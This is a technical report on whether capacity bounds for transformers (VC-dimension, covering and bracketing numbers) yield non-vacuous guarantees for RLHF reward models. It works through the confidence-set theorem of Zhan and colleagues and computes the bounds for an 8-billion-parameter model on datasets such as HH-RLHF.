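The operation-counting theorem does not allow square roots, which transformers normally use in layer normalisation. This step subtracts the mean from each hidden state and divides the result by its standard deviation (plus a small constant for stability). *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, even with this step included, a softmax transformer with a fixed architecture has VC-dimension at most of order T⁴. The bound holds with or without masking and residual connections, and wherever in the block the normalisation takes place.

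The proof by Dooley and colleagues uses a general theorem by Karpinski and Macintyre for smooth functions. ReLUs are not smooth, so the proof first writes out a separate case for each combination of on and off units. The number of cases is exponential in T, but only its logarithm enters the bound.

Each case still contains exponentials within exponentials, because the scores in one block depend on the softmax weights in the block before. Extra variables untangle them. One variable s stands for each score and another, z, for each softmax weight, with the equation

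z·(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_T)) = e^s.

For the square root of v, the proof adds a variable u with u⁴ = v and writes u² for the root. This leaves a system of polynomial equations in which every exponent is linear. A theorem that Askold Khovanskii published in 1991 then limits the number of separate pieces in the solution set. The logarithm of this limit grows with the square of the number of exponentials. Since that number is of order T², the bound is of order T⁴.

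Dooley and colleagues do not specify how the constant depends on the architecture, so the theorem gives no figure for a particular model. Their proof has to handle up to W inputs at once, where W is the number of parameters. Each input has its own exponentials, and squaring the total again produces a factor of W². The new theorem is therefore no tighter than operation counting, but it applies to transformers closer to those in use.

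Even a bound of order T⁴ rules out some functions. One example comes from the class of yes/no functions that depend only on how often each of six symbols occurs in the input. The number of possible combinations of counts grows as T⁵, and the class shatters a set with one input for each combination. When T is large, there are therefore functions in this class that a softmax transformer of fixed size cannot compute with any choice of weights. Dooley and colleagues also show, with an argument similar to the one for ReLU networks, that such a transformer can't extract the b-th binary digit of an input number if b grows faster than T⁴.

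Dooley and colleagues prove a lower bound of order T, but it relies on the positional encoding, a vector that marks each token's position. They construct a transformer for strings of zeros and ones. Its weights are fixed, and its positional encoding at position i contains the desired label for strings with exactly i ones. Changing these T entries can produce any labelling of T strings, one string for each number of ones from 1 to T.

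The positional encoding thus acts as T trainable parameters, while the upper bound assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as T grows, so the two bounds apply to slightly different classes. When Dooley and colleagues let up to T of a transformer's input vectors vary freely, their upper bound rises to order T⁶, and free positional encodings should have a similar effect. If the positional encoding is fixed, the table construction proves growth of only log T. For a fixed number of parameters, the true growth could therefore be anywhere between log T and T⁴.

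Dooley and colleagues calculate that, ignoring logarithmic factors in n, their softmax bound limits the gap between training error and true error to order T²/√n, compared with √(log T / n) for hard attention. Even if the constant were 1, the softmax bound would need more than T⁴ comparisons to fall below 1, which is 280 trillion for 4,096 tokens. Bounds based on the size of the weights can avoid any dependence on T, but they measure capacity differently.

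### From the theorems to real reward models

The reference case is modelled on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which uses softmax attention. That model's feed-forward networks and normalisation also differ from those in the hard-attention theorem.

The feed-forward networks have gated units, which apply an activation function to one linear function of the hidden state and multiply the result by another. In the simplest version, the gated ReLU, the output is x·max(0, y), where x and y are the two linear functions. Like other piecewise-polynomial activations, it makes the degree of the polynomials grow exponentially with depth. Yang and colleagues note that this adds a factor of L to their upper bound, which becomes order WL² log T up to further logarithms.

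In practice the increase is smaller than it sounds, because the logarithm of the degree is added to the other logarithms in each block, so the extra term is of order WL². With 32 blocks, L is less than log₂(TW) ≈ 45.

Llama models, however, use the SwiGLU gate, which replaces max(0, y) with y·sigmoid(y) and so contains an exponential. The hard-attention proof fails for this gate, as it does for softmax. Operation counting still works, but the count rises by one exponential for each gated unit and token.

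Llama uses a simplified normalisation that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. It still requires a square root, so neither the hard-attention theorem nor operation counting applies to it.

The table lists what each theorem covers, with constants left out.

| Theorem | Attention | Feed-forward units | Layer normalisation | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Hard | ReLU | No | WL log(TW) |
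| Yang and colleagues, extended | Hard | Gated ReLU | No | WL² log T, up to further logarithms |
| Operation counting | Softmax | ReLU or SwiGLU | No | W²E² (leading term) |
| Dooley and colleagues | Softmax | ReLU | Yes | T⁴ for a fixed architecture |

None of these theorems, as stated, covers a model that combines softmax, SwiGLU and normalisation, but the method of Dooley and colleagues could probably cover one. The sigmoid in SwiGLU uses an exponential and a division, which their proof already handles for softmax. The number of extra exponentials grows only in proportion to T, so the order T⁴ should not change.

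The WL log(TW) formula was proved for hard-attention transformers, so applying it to a real reward model, which uses softmax, relies on a theorem about a different architecture. The proven upper bounds for softmax are far larger, and no lower bound applies to Llama's exact architecture, whose true capacity could be lower. The hard-attention formula is still useful for checking whether a guarantee is vacuous, because if it far exceeds the number of comparisons, the softmax bounds do too.

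## From capacity to the width of a confidence set

A trained chatbot's answers differ from those in the data, so theorists of RLHF try to bound how much true reward the chatbot loses through the reward model's mistakes. One approach forms a confidence set of all reward functions that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one, and trains the chatbot to do well under all of them. The size of this set depends on the logarithm of a bracketing number, so a capacity theorem helps only if it leads to a bound on that number.

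### From scores to comparisons

Comparing two answers instead of scoring one doubles the number of forward passes but adds no weights. For ReLU and hard-attention networks, it changes only terms inside the logarithm of the capacity bound.

Covering numbers change just as little. If two reward models' scores differ by at most η on every answer, their score gaps r1 − r0 differ by at most 2η on every pair. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so their preference probabilities differ by at most η/2. Any cover of the scores at radius η is therefore also a cover of the preference probabilities at radius η/2.

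A bracket is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, and it contains a preference model if the model's probabilities for both outcomes lie between them for every pair of answers. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) builds brackets from a cover by moving each probability down and up by ε/4. Each of the two outcomes then contributes ε/2, for a total width of ε. Covering the scores to within ε/2 is enough for this. Conversely, *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) notes that the covering number at distance ε is at most the bracketing number at 2ε. Either number can be used as long as the distance is the largest difference over all inputs.

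### The confidence set and its guarantee

Zhan and colleagues study a learner that has a fixed set of comparisons and cannot collect more. They call a rule for choosing answers a policy, and a chatbot is one example. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the reward function with the highest log-likelihood on the n comparisons.
2. Form the confidence set, which contains every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of that maximum.
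3. For each policy and each reward function in the set, compute the policy's average reward minus that of a fixed reference policy. Choose the policy for which the smallest of these differences is largest.

The last step is pessimistic because it judges each policy by the least favourable reward function that the data allow. It needs a reference policy because comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, and subtracting the reference policy's reward cancels that constant.

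Suppose that 100 annotators compare the same two answers and 73 of them prefer answer 1. The log-likelihood reaches its maximum, −58.3, at a score gap of about 1. With a slack of 2, the confidence set contains the reward functions with a gap between about 0.56 and 1.46. With a slack of 11, the range is about 0 to 2.2, so the set includes reward functions that score the two answers equally.

The theorem sets the slack to

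ζ = c·log(N(1/n)/δ),

where N(1/n) is the number of brackets of width 1/n needed to contain the whole class, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and c is a constant. The width 1/n comes from the proof, which replaces each preference model by the upper function of its bracket. The upper function's two probabilities can add up to slightly more than 1, but to no more than 1 + 1/n. Over n comparisons the excess multiplies to at most (1 + 1/n)^n, which is less than e. The logarithm of N appears because the proof has to cover all N upper functions at once. Working through the constants shows that a slack of ln(N/δ) + 1.7 is enough for the set to contain the true reward, so c is close to 1 when N is large.

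Let J(π) be the average true reward of policy π's answers. Theorem 1 of Zhan and colleagues compares the learned policy with any target policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(target) − J(learned) ≤ C·κ·√(c′·log(N(1/n)/δ) / n),

where c′ is another constant. The theorem assumes that the true reward belongs to the class, that all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, and that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry model (or a similar one). It also assumes that the learner knows how each action changes the situation. This is true for a chatbot, since each new token is simply added to the text.

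The square root appears because likelihood theory bounds a squared error. For every reward function in the confidence set, the predicted preference probabilities differ from those of the true reward function by an average squared error of order log(N/δ)/n. The factors κ and C convert this into a bound on the chatbot's reward.

κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the sigmoid between −r_max and r_max, which works out as

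κ = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max).

For r_max = 5, κ is about 150. It is large because a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 causes a large error in the estimated score gap. Near a gap of zero, an error of one percentage point in the probability changes the estimated gap by about 0.04. If the true gap is 5, estimating the probability as 98.3% instead of 99.3% lowers the estimated gap to about 4.1. κ is even larger for long tasks in which rewards add up over many steps, because r_max grows with the number of steps and κ grows exponentially with r_max. Zhan and colleagues show that having people compare single steps can avoid this growth, because the relevant range of values is then often much smaller.

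The coverage factor C measures how much larger a reward function's error can be on the target policy's answers than on the data. For each reward function in the class, the average error in the score gaps between the target's and the reference's answers is divided by the root-mean-square error in the score gaps between the paired answers in the data. C is the largest of these ratios, or zero if all are negative. If the reference policy produced the second answer in each pair, C is at most the square root of the largest ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability as a first answer in the data. If that ratio is 100, C is at most 10. If the data could never contain some of the target's answers, C may be infinite.

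When the target is the reference policy, C is zero, so the theorem guarantees that the learned policy is at least as good as the reference, however large log N is.

For other targets, the bound is vacuous once it reaches r_max, because no policy can lose more than that. If C and c′ were both 1, the bound would be useful only if log(N/δ) were below n·r_max²/κ². With r_max = 5, this threshold is about n/900, so the theorem requires far more data than the simple rule that n should exceed the capacity.

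The same quantity appears in related work. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) let the learner choose which pairs people compare. Their confidence set uses the average log-likelihood instead of the sum, so they divide the slack by the number of comparisons, but κ and log N enter their bound in the same way. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes a finite class for simplicity and refers to standard covering arguments for infinite ones.

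Zhan and colleagues calculate log N only for linear rewards, where the score is an inner product of d fixed features and d trainable weights. In that case, log N is of order d·log(BR/ε), where B limits the length of the weight vector and R the length of the feature vector. This covers a reward model in which developers train only the linear head. If they train the whole deep network, they still need a separate calculation of log N.

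### Pseudo-dimension bounds average distance

The capacity theorems provide a pseudo-dimension d. If the distance between two functions is their average difference over some distribution of inputs, a standard result bounds the logarithm of the covering number by about d·log(r_max/ε). A similar bound holds for the largest difference on a fixed sample. In the form that Jiao and colleagues use, the logarithm is at most

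d·log(e·m·r_max/ε)

for m sample points. The sample size m enters only through the logarithm.

Neither result bounds the brackets in the theorem of Zhan and colleagues, which must hold for every possible pair of answers. Covering a class everywhere can take infinitely many functions even when a finite number cover it on average. For example, the class of functions that give a score of 5 to every number below some cut-off and 0 to the rest has pseudo-dimension 1. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 25 of these functions, with cut-offs at 0.02, 0.06 and so on up to 0.98, cover the class to within 0.1 on average. But any two functions with different cut-offs differ by 5 at the points in between, so no finite number of functions covers the class to within 0.1 everywhere.

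We can avoid this problem for text because there are only finitely many texts of a given length. If the sample contains every possible input, the largest difference on the sample is the largest difference anywhere. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^T inputs of length T, so log m is T·ln V. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) gives a typical vocabulary size of 30,000 to 100,000 tokens. For 100,000 tokens and T = 4,096, log m is about 47,000. The resulting bound on log N is valid, but it is about 47,000 times the pseudo-dimension.

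It should also be possible to prove a guarantee that needs only the sample version. For losses that satisfy Lipschitz and convexity conditions, He and colleagues bound the excess error by a constant times (log N)/n plus a term proportional to the resolution, where N is the covering number on a sample. The Bradley–Terry log-likelihood satisfies conditions of this kind when scores are bounded, although the constant depends on κ. Such a theorem would differ from the one above and would make the pseudo-dimension directly relevant to reward models.

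### Covering the weights brings back depth

Another approach is to cover the weights themselves. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, explains that if a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the function, a fine grid of weight settings gives a cover of the functions.

Suppose that every weight lies between −B and B, and that changing all the weights by at most η changes every score by at most Λη. The number Λ is a Lipschitz constant. To keep the scores within ε, each weight must be within ε/Λ of a grid point, which takes about BΛ/ε grid points per weight. The whole grid has (BΛ/ε)^W points, so

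log N ≤ W·log(BΛ/ε).

*Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (2019) uses covers of the same form for image networks. Since the scores are close on every input, the cover also gives valid brackets. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) constructs brackets this way in RLHF, for a class with Lipschitz constant 1.

For a deep network, Λ can be very large. A chain of L layers with one weight each computes w_L × … × w_2 × w_1 × x. If all the weights are 2 and x is 1, changing the first weight by η changes the output by 2^(L−1)·η. With 32 layers, that is about 2 billion times η. The grid must be finer by the same factor, but only the logarithm of that factor, about 21, enters log N.

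*Smoothness Adaptivity in Constant-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) gives an explicit version for networks with L layers of width M. When the slope of the activation function is at most 1 and B is large enough, the logarithm of the covering number is at most

2(L + d)·M²·log(4^(L+1)·d·M^L·B^(L+1) / ε),

where d is now the number of inputs to the network. If L is well above d, the factor in front is about twice the number of weights. The powers of L inside the logarithm turn into a factor of L outside it, so the bound is again of order parameters times depth. For 32 layers of width 4,096 and B = 1, these powers contribute about 310 for each unit of the factor in front. The resolution needed for brackets of width 1/n contributes only about 13 when n is 170,000.

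The extra factor of L arises in the covering bound because later layers may magnify a rounding error in an early weight. In the VC-dimension bounds, it comes instead from bit extraction, which uses depth to read many labels from one very precise weight.

If no layer can magnify differences, the factor disappears. The spectral norm of a matrix is the most it can multiply the length of a vector. Suppose every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, the activation function has a slope of at most 1, and the input has length at most 1. Changing every entry of an M × M matrix by at most η then changes its output by at most Mη, and later layers do not enlarge this change. Adding up the changes from L layers gives Λ ≤ LM. For the same 32 layers of width 4,096, log Λ is only about 12.

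More generally, the bound grows with the logarithm of the product of the layers' norms. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes an earlier generalisation bound that scales with this logarithm and with the square root of the number of parameters. For 32 layers, the logarithm is 32·ln 2, or about 22, if each layer has a norm of 2, and zero if each has a norm of 1.

Transformers don't automatically meet the condition. Their residual connections add each layer's input to its output, and this sum can double differences even when the layer itself does not magnify them. Over 32 such layers, this again allows a factor of 2^32. A small norm bound has to apply to the sum, and developers do not normally enforce one.

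The exponentials in softmax make VC-dimension hard to bound, but they cause no difficulty for this method. Softmax changes smoothly with its scores, and its output is a weighted average of the values, which stays bounded however many tokens there are. Kong and colleagues cover softmax transformers using their Lipschitz constants and obtain a logarithm that does not depend on document length. Hard attention is unsuitable for this method because an arbitrarily small change in a weight can change which position it selects. Softmax therefore has the better bound on uniform covering numbers, even though hard attention has the better bound on VC-dimension.

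Both kinds of bound still grow with the parameter count. *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) points out that the 2019 bound for convolutional networks scales with the number of parameters even if training hardly moves the weights from their starting values. However, a weight used in many places counts only once, so a transformer does not need a separate grid for every token position.

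### Counting stored models

Computers store weights with finite precision, which makes the simplest argument the most general. If each of W weights takes b bits, there are at most 2^(bW) different settings and hence at most 2^(bW) reward functions. Each function can serve as both the lower and the upper function of its own bracket, so

log N ≤ b·W·ln 2.

With 16-bit weights, this is about 11 per weight. The bound needs no theorem about the architecture, so it holds for softmax, SwiGLU and any kind of normalisation. It does not depend on depth, context length or the required resolution.

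Finite precision also limits the VC-dimension to bW, since a class can shatter k inputs only if it contains at least 2^k functions. For a deep network this may be far below the bound for real-valued weights.

Covering the weights with a grid is closely related to the counting argument, because a grid rounds them. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the Lipschitz constant Λ is 1, brackets of width 1/n for n = 170,000 comparisons require about 340,000 grid points per weight, or just over 18 bits. A larger Λ requires more bits. The counting argument avoids this because the computer has already rounded the weights, and the class contains only the rounded models.

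The theorem assumes that the class contains the true reward, but no network is likely to reproduce people's preferences exactly, whether its weights are 16-bit or real-valued.

### When the confidence set is trivial

A large slack can make the confidence set useless, and it is possible to say exactly how large is too large, whatever the data.

The indifferent reward model gives every answer the same score. A network can represent it by setting the weights of its final layer to zero. This model assigns each choice a probability of one half, so its log-likelihood is −n·ln 2. A log-likelihood can never exceed zero here, so the best model is ahead by at most n·ln 2. Therefore, if

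ζ ≥ n·ln 2 ≈ 0.69n,

the confidence set contains the indifferent model.

A similar calculation covers the whole class. The largest possible mistake is to give the rejected answer a score of r_max and the preferred answer a score of 0. The model then assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^(r_max)). No function in the class can do worse than this on all n comparisons, so if

ζ ≥ n·ln(1 + e^(r_max)),

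the confidence set contains every function in the class. For r_max = 5, the threshold is about 5.007n. In fact n·r_max is already enough, because the best model also can't assign any choice a probability above 1/(1 + e^(−r_max)). A confidence set this large includes reward models that get every comparison in the data wrong, if the class contains any.

With real data, the confidence set usually includes the indifferent model at a slack much smaller than n·ln 2, because annotators disagree and even the best model has a log-likelihood well below zero. In the example with 100 annotators, a slack of 11 was enough, while n·ln 2 is 69.

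If someone sets the slack by counting stored models, with c = 1, the slack is at least b·W·ln 2, so it reaches the first threshold, n·ln 2, once bW ≥ n. The confidence set therefore contains the indifferent model whenever the network has at least as many bits as there are comparisons. With 16-bit weights and r_max = 5, the set contains the whole class once W is at least about 0.45n. These calculations use an upper bound on log N. The true value could be smaller, but a user who wants the guarantee needs a slack that is proven to be large enough.

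The first threshold already undermines pessimistic planning. Under the indifferent model, every policy has the same average reward and therefore zero advantage over the reference policy, so no policy's worst-case advantage across the confidence set can exceed zero. The reference policy has zero advantage under every reward function, so no policy has a better worst case, and the planner may as well return the reference policy.

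If the confidence set contains the whole of a rich class, the planner must choose the reference policy, because every other policy has a negative worst-case advantage over it. A class is "rich" here if, for every policy that differs from the reference, it contains a reward function under which the reference does better. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, while another policy gives A 90% of the time. A reward function that scores A as 0 and B as 5 gives the reference an average of 2.5 and the other policy 0.5, so the other policy's advantage is −2. If the other policy preferred B, swapping the scores would have the same effect.

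The learned policy is still guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference, because the two are the same. If the reference is the policy that produced the answers in the dataset, the algorithm returns a chatbot that imitates those answers and ignores what people preferred. A less rich class could avoid this. For example, if every reward function in the class scored A above B, the planner would choose A even without data.

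Practitioners don't have to use the theoretical slack. Zhan and colleagues note that their planning step is hard to compute in general, and suggest replacing the strict limit on log-likelihood with a penalty for fitting the data badly. Pace and colleagues make the slack a hyperparameter that the user sets. A slack smaller than the theoretical one may well give a better chatbot, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that the confidence set contains the true reward.

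### Why extra parameters stop changing the bound

For covers on a sample, capacity stops mattering once it exceeds the number of comparisons. Each comparison depends on one score gap between −r_max and r_max. To record it to within ε, r_max/ε values are enough. All possible combinations of gaps on n comparisons therefore need at most (r_max/ε)^n values, and the logarithm of the covering number is at most

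n·log(r_max/ε),

whatever the class. With r_max = 5 and ε = 0.1, this is about 3.9n.

When d is well below n, the pseudo-dimension gives a tighter bound than the general limit, and adding parameters loosens it. He et al. use the form d·log(2e·n·r_max/(ε·d)), which becomes n·log(2e·r_max/ε) when d reaches n. This matches the general limit up to a constant inside the logarithm. Beyond that point, the general limit applies, and the bound no longer depends on d or the number of parameters.

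The bound levels off at a value too high to be useful. Dividing 3.9n by n and taking the square root gives about 2, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help while d exceeds n, because the limit grows in proportion to n. A coarser resolution lowers the logarithm, but the logarithm falls to 1 only when ε is about 1.8, and an error of that size in the score gaps is too large for a useful guarantee.

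The uniform bracketing bounds, by contrast, keep growing with W. Doubling the number of parameters doubles the slack given by the counting argument. Once the slack exceeds n·r_max, however, the confidence set contains the whole class, so adding more slack does not change it.

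## The numbers for billion-parameter reward models

In the reference case (W = 8 billion, L = 32, T = 4,096), a capacity bound must be well below the 170,000 comparisons to guarantee anything. The calculations below use 1 for any constant that a theorem leaves unspecified. They use base-2 logarithms for VC-dimension and natural logarithms for likelihoods.

### Four bounds on capacity

The ReLU theorem of Bartlett and colleagues has explicit constants, so it needs no guesswork. A fully connected network with 32 equally wide layers reaches 8 billion weights when each layer has about 15,800 units, because 32 × 15,800² is about 8 × 10^9. Its effective depth is 33/2 = 16.5. R is 15,800 × 528, or about 8.3 million. The logarithm in the theorem then comes to 31.1, and

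VC-dimension ≤ 32 + 16.5 × (8 × 10^9) × 31.1 ≈ 4.1 × 10^12.

That is about 510 per parameter. The alternative bound of order WU, where U is the number of units, gives 4 × 10^15, which is too large to be useful here.

A better proof could not lower the general bound by much. Bartlett and colleagues state the exact size of the networks in their lower bound, so we can work out the largest one that fits within 28 layers and 8 billion parameters. With five rounds of digit extraction and 21 digits per round, it shatters 8.0 × 10^11 inputs, so no upper bound that depends only on W and L can be lower than that. The network is strange, though, because about 7.7 billion of its parameters are stored weights with 105 binary digits each, and every stored weight has its own input.

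For hard-attention transformers, Yang and colleagues leave the constant unspecified. With a constant of 1, the bound is

W·L·log₂(TW) = (8 × 10^9) × 32 × 44.9 ≈ 1.15 × 10^13.

We can check whether a constant of 1 is sensible by counting the regions for one architecture. Suppose that each block has 32 heads, 14,336 ReLUs and an equal share of the parameters. The logarithm is then about 62 for the cuts from attention and about 46 for the cuts from the ReLUs. Multiplying their sum by W and by the effective depth of 16.5 gives 1.4 × 10^13, so a constant of 1 is too low for this architecture, but only by about a quarter.

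Softmax is far worse. With 32 heads per block, the exponential count of Jiao and colleagues, of order LHT², comes to

E = 32 × 32 × 4,096² ≈ 1.7 × 10^10,

and the leading term of the operation-counting bound, W²E², is about 1.9 × 10^40. Leaving out the pairs of positions that the causal mask rules out would halve E and divide the bound by four, which cancels the factor of four for comparing two answers instead of scoring one. The other form of the theorem, which treats exponentials like any other step, gives more than 10^47, because a pass over 4,096 tokens takes some 70 trillion steps.

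A reward model with eight billion 16-bit weights is stored in 1.28 × 10^11 bits, so there are at most 2^(1.28 × 10^11) such reward functions, and their VC-dimension is at most 1.28 × 10^11. This bound is lower than the capacity of the digit-storing ReLU network above because that network needs weights with 105 digits, which 16 bits cannot hold.

| Method | Architecture covered | Capacity bound | Bound divided by n |
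|---|---|---|---|
| Region counting | ReLU network | 4.1 × 10^12 | 24 million |
| Region counting, constant 1 | Hard-attention transformer | 1.15 × 10^13 | 68 million |
| Operation counting | Softmax transformer without normalisation | 1.9 × 10^40 | 1.1 × 10^35 |
| Counting stored models | Any, with 16-bit weights | 1.28 × 10^11 | 750,000 |

Of the four arguments, the crudest gives the smallest number and is the only one that covers a real Llama-based reward model, so it is the natural choice for the rest of this report.

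### The slack against its two thresholds

With c = 1, counting stored models gives a slack of

ζ = 1.28 × 10^11 × ln 2 ≈ 8.9 × 10^10.

A 5% failure probability adds only 3 to this. The threshold is n·ln 2, or 1.2 × 10^5, for the indifferent reward model and n·ln(1 + e^5), or 8.5 × 10^5, for the whole class. The slack is about 750,000 times the first threshold and about 100,000 times the second.

Any two reward functions in the class differ by at most 850,000 in log-likelihood on this dataset, but the confidence set includes any function whose log-likelihood is within 89 billion of the maximum. The set therefore contains the whole class, and would even if every label were reversed.

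Using the pseudo-dimension multiplies the capacity by about 47,000, which makes the bound even looser. The hard-attention bound then gives a log bracketing number of up to 5.4 × 10^17, about six million times the storage-based figure.

### Error rates and rewards

For a finite class of N functions, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value) bounds the gap between true and training error by

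√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

With N = 2^(1.28 × 10^11), √(ln N / n) is √(8.9 × 10^10 / 340,000), or about 510. Any value above 1 is vacuous. For the other three capacities, √(capacity/n) is about 4,900 for the ReLU network, 8,200 for hard attention and 3 × 10^17 for softmax.

The guarantee of Zhan and colleagues concerns reward instead of error. With r_max = 5, κ is about 150, and if the coverage factor and the remaining constant are both 1, the bound on the policy's loss is

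150 × √(8.9 × 10^10 / 170,000) ≈ 109,000.

No policy can lose more than 5. The coverage factor could be smaller than 1 for a target policy very close to the reference, but this bound is informative only if the factor is below about 0.00005.

### Break-even sizes

Solving these formulas in reverse gives the number of comparisons that an 8-billion-parameter model needs and the number of 16-bit parameters that 170,000 comparisons can support.

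| Aim | Comparisons needed for 8 billion parameters | Parameters supported by 170,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Slack below the indifference threshold | 1.3 × 10^11 | 10,600 |
| Error gap below 0.5 | 1.8 × 10^11 | 7,700 |
| Error gap below 0.05 | 1.8 × 10^13 | 76 |
| Bound on lost reward below r_max = 5 | 8 × 10^13 | 16 |

The first row would take about 15 comparisons from every person alive. That figure is optimistic, because it is the minimum at which excluding the indifferent model becomes possible. If people agreed with the better reward function only 73% of the time on every pair, that function would gain 0.11 per comparison over the indifferent model, and excluding the indifferent model would take about 8 × 10^11 comparisons.

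One real method fits within the limit of 10,600 parameters, which is to freeze the language model and train only the linear head. If the model has 4,096 hidden values, the head has 4,096 weights to learn, or 65,536 bits. The slack falls to about 45,000, below the indifference threshold of 118,000, and the error gap is at most 0.37. This guarantee is weak but not vacuous. It holds only if nobody used the comparisons to train the frozen part, and it bounds only the gap, so a frozen model with poor features could still have a high error.

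Even for the linear head, the bound in the reward guarantee is about 78, still above the limit of 5. Zhan and colleagues' version for linear rewards requires e^(2·r_max)·d/ε² comparisons to limit the loss to ε with d weights, leaving out logarithms and the coverage factor. For d = 4,096, r_max = 5 and a loss of 1, that is 90 million comparisons. They compare their bound with an earlier one by Banghua Zhu and colleagues, which has an exponential factor of e^(4BR), where BR is at least r_max. The earlier bound would require at least 2 trillion comparisons.

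### Real datasets and models

Public preference datasets vary more in how their makers obtained the labels than in their order of magnitude:

- HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022, has about 170,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness.
- Stanford Human Preferences infers about 385,000 preferences from votes on Reddit comments.
- UltraFeedback has about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, which GPT-4 rated. Developers often use one pair per prompt.
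- HelpSteer3, from NVIDIA, has about 40,000 human preferences, and NVIDIA used them to train 70-billion-parameter reward models.

Skywork-Reward-V2 is the outlier. It trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on about 26 million pairs, selected from a pool of 40 million by combining human checking with automatic labelling.

The table gives the stored bits per comparison, 16W/n. The threshold for the indifferent model corresponds to a ratio of 1, and the threshold for the whole class to a ratio of about 7.2. The rows for UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences use the reference model's size.

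| Dataset | Comparisons (rounded) | Parameters | 16W/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 40,000 | 70 billion | 28 million |
| UltraFeedback, one pair per prompt | 64,000 | 8 billion | 2 million |
| Skywork-Reward | 80,000 | 8 billion | 1.6 million |
| HH-RLHF | 170,000 | 8 billion | 750,000 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 385,000 | 8 billion | 330,000 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, largest model | 26 million | 8 billion | 4,900 |
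| Skywork-Reward-V2, smallest model | 26 million | 0.6 billion | 370 |

UltraFeedback has four answers per prompt, so using all six possible pairs would give it 384,000 comparisons and lower its ratio to about 330,000. But pairs that share an answer are not independent draws, so the theorems would not strictly apply.

Skywork-Reward-V2 has 26 million comparisons, over 150 times as many as HH-RLHF, but its smallest model still has 370 bits of parameters per comparison. At one bit per comparison, the dataset would support about 1.6 million 16-bit parameters.

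### How much the assumptions matter

The slack is far enough above the indifference threshold that setting unknown constants to 1 is not a serious weakness here. Bringing the slack below the threshold would require c to be less than about one millionth, while working through the proof gives a value near 1.

In classical statistics, the usual 95% confidence set for a well-behaved model with d parameters and far more than d observations allows the log-likelihood to fall short of its maximum by about 1.9 when d = 1 and about d/2 when d is large. This theory doesn't apply when parameters outnumber observations, but even if it did, it would allow a shortfall of about 4 billion for 8 billion parameters, which is 34,000 times the indifference threshold.

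The upper limit on rewards, r_max, has no effect on the indifference threshold. The whole-class threshold grows roughly as n·r_max, so the slack would fall below it only if r_max exceeded 520,000. At r_max = 10, κ is about 22,000 and the bound on lost reward is 16 million. Lowering r_max reduces the bound relative to r_max until r_max is about 1.5 and κ about 7, where the bound is still more than 3,200 times the most that a policy can lose.

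The bound depends on the number of parameters multiplied by the bits per weight. With 170,000 comparisons and 16-bit weights, the ratio of bits to comparisons is 33,000 for a 350-million-parameter model and 6.6 million for a 70-billion-parameter model. Using one-bit weights in the reference model would lower its ratio from 750,000 to 47,000 and its error-gap bound from 510 to about 130. This smaller bound applies only to models that actually have one-bit weights, and rounding a finished 16-bit model to one bit would change its scores.

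Combining all the favourable choices brings the bounds much closer to being informative. A model with 350 million one-bit weights, the smallest size in the usual range, trained on 26 million pairs has 13.5 weights per pair. The bound on the error gap is then about 2.2. The slack is 2.4 × 10^8, which exceeds the whole-class threshold of 1.3 × 10^8, so the confidence set still contains every model in the class.

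### How implemented algorithms choose the slack

Algorithms that people have run do not use the theoretical value. Pace and colleagues leave the choice to the user because the exact values from their analysis "cannot be estimated". Their implementation trains five reward networks, each on a different random resample of the preferences, and uses the largest difference between any two of their scores as the uncertainty, without constructing an explicit confidence set. The policy then maximises the average score minus λ times this uncertainty. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious, much as a larger slack would. Pace and colleagues set λ by hand to 0.1 in two small test environments and to 1 in a simulation of sepsis treatment, without deriving either number from the capacity of the networks.

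Their experiments also show that the theoretical slack is too large to be useful even for networks much smaller than language models. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the reward network has five hidden layers and more than 180,000 parameters. The algorithm came within 20 points of the target performance, on a scale of 100, after about 50 preferences, which the experimenters generated from the true reward. Counting 16-bit weights would give a slack of about 2 million for this network, but with 50 preferences, a slack of 35 is enough to admit the indifferent model.

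Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the slack with a penalty, but they give no value for its coefficient, β. Their version takes gradient steps on the policy to increase its advantage over the reference, and on the reward function to decrease that advantage, with a penalty of β per unit of log-likelihood for fitting the data badly. A large β keeps the reward function close to the best fit, as a small slack does. They ran no experiments with this method.

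*OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a confidence set in its theorem and an ensemble in its code. The confidence set contains the reward functions whose score gaps stay within a certain radius of the best fit's, and that radius depends on the logarithm of the size of the class. The algorithm as implemented instead trains several reward networks that share every layer except the last, and asks for preferences where the resulting estimates of long-term reward disagree most. To be cautious, it reduces the weight on future rewards where those estimates vary most. In tests of reduced weights from 0.5 to 0.95, values of 0.7 to 0.8 worked well. With only ten preferences per task, the algorithm averaged 65 points on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, against 57 for the best alternative tested.

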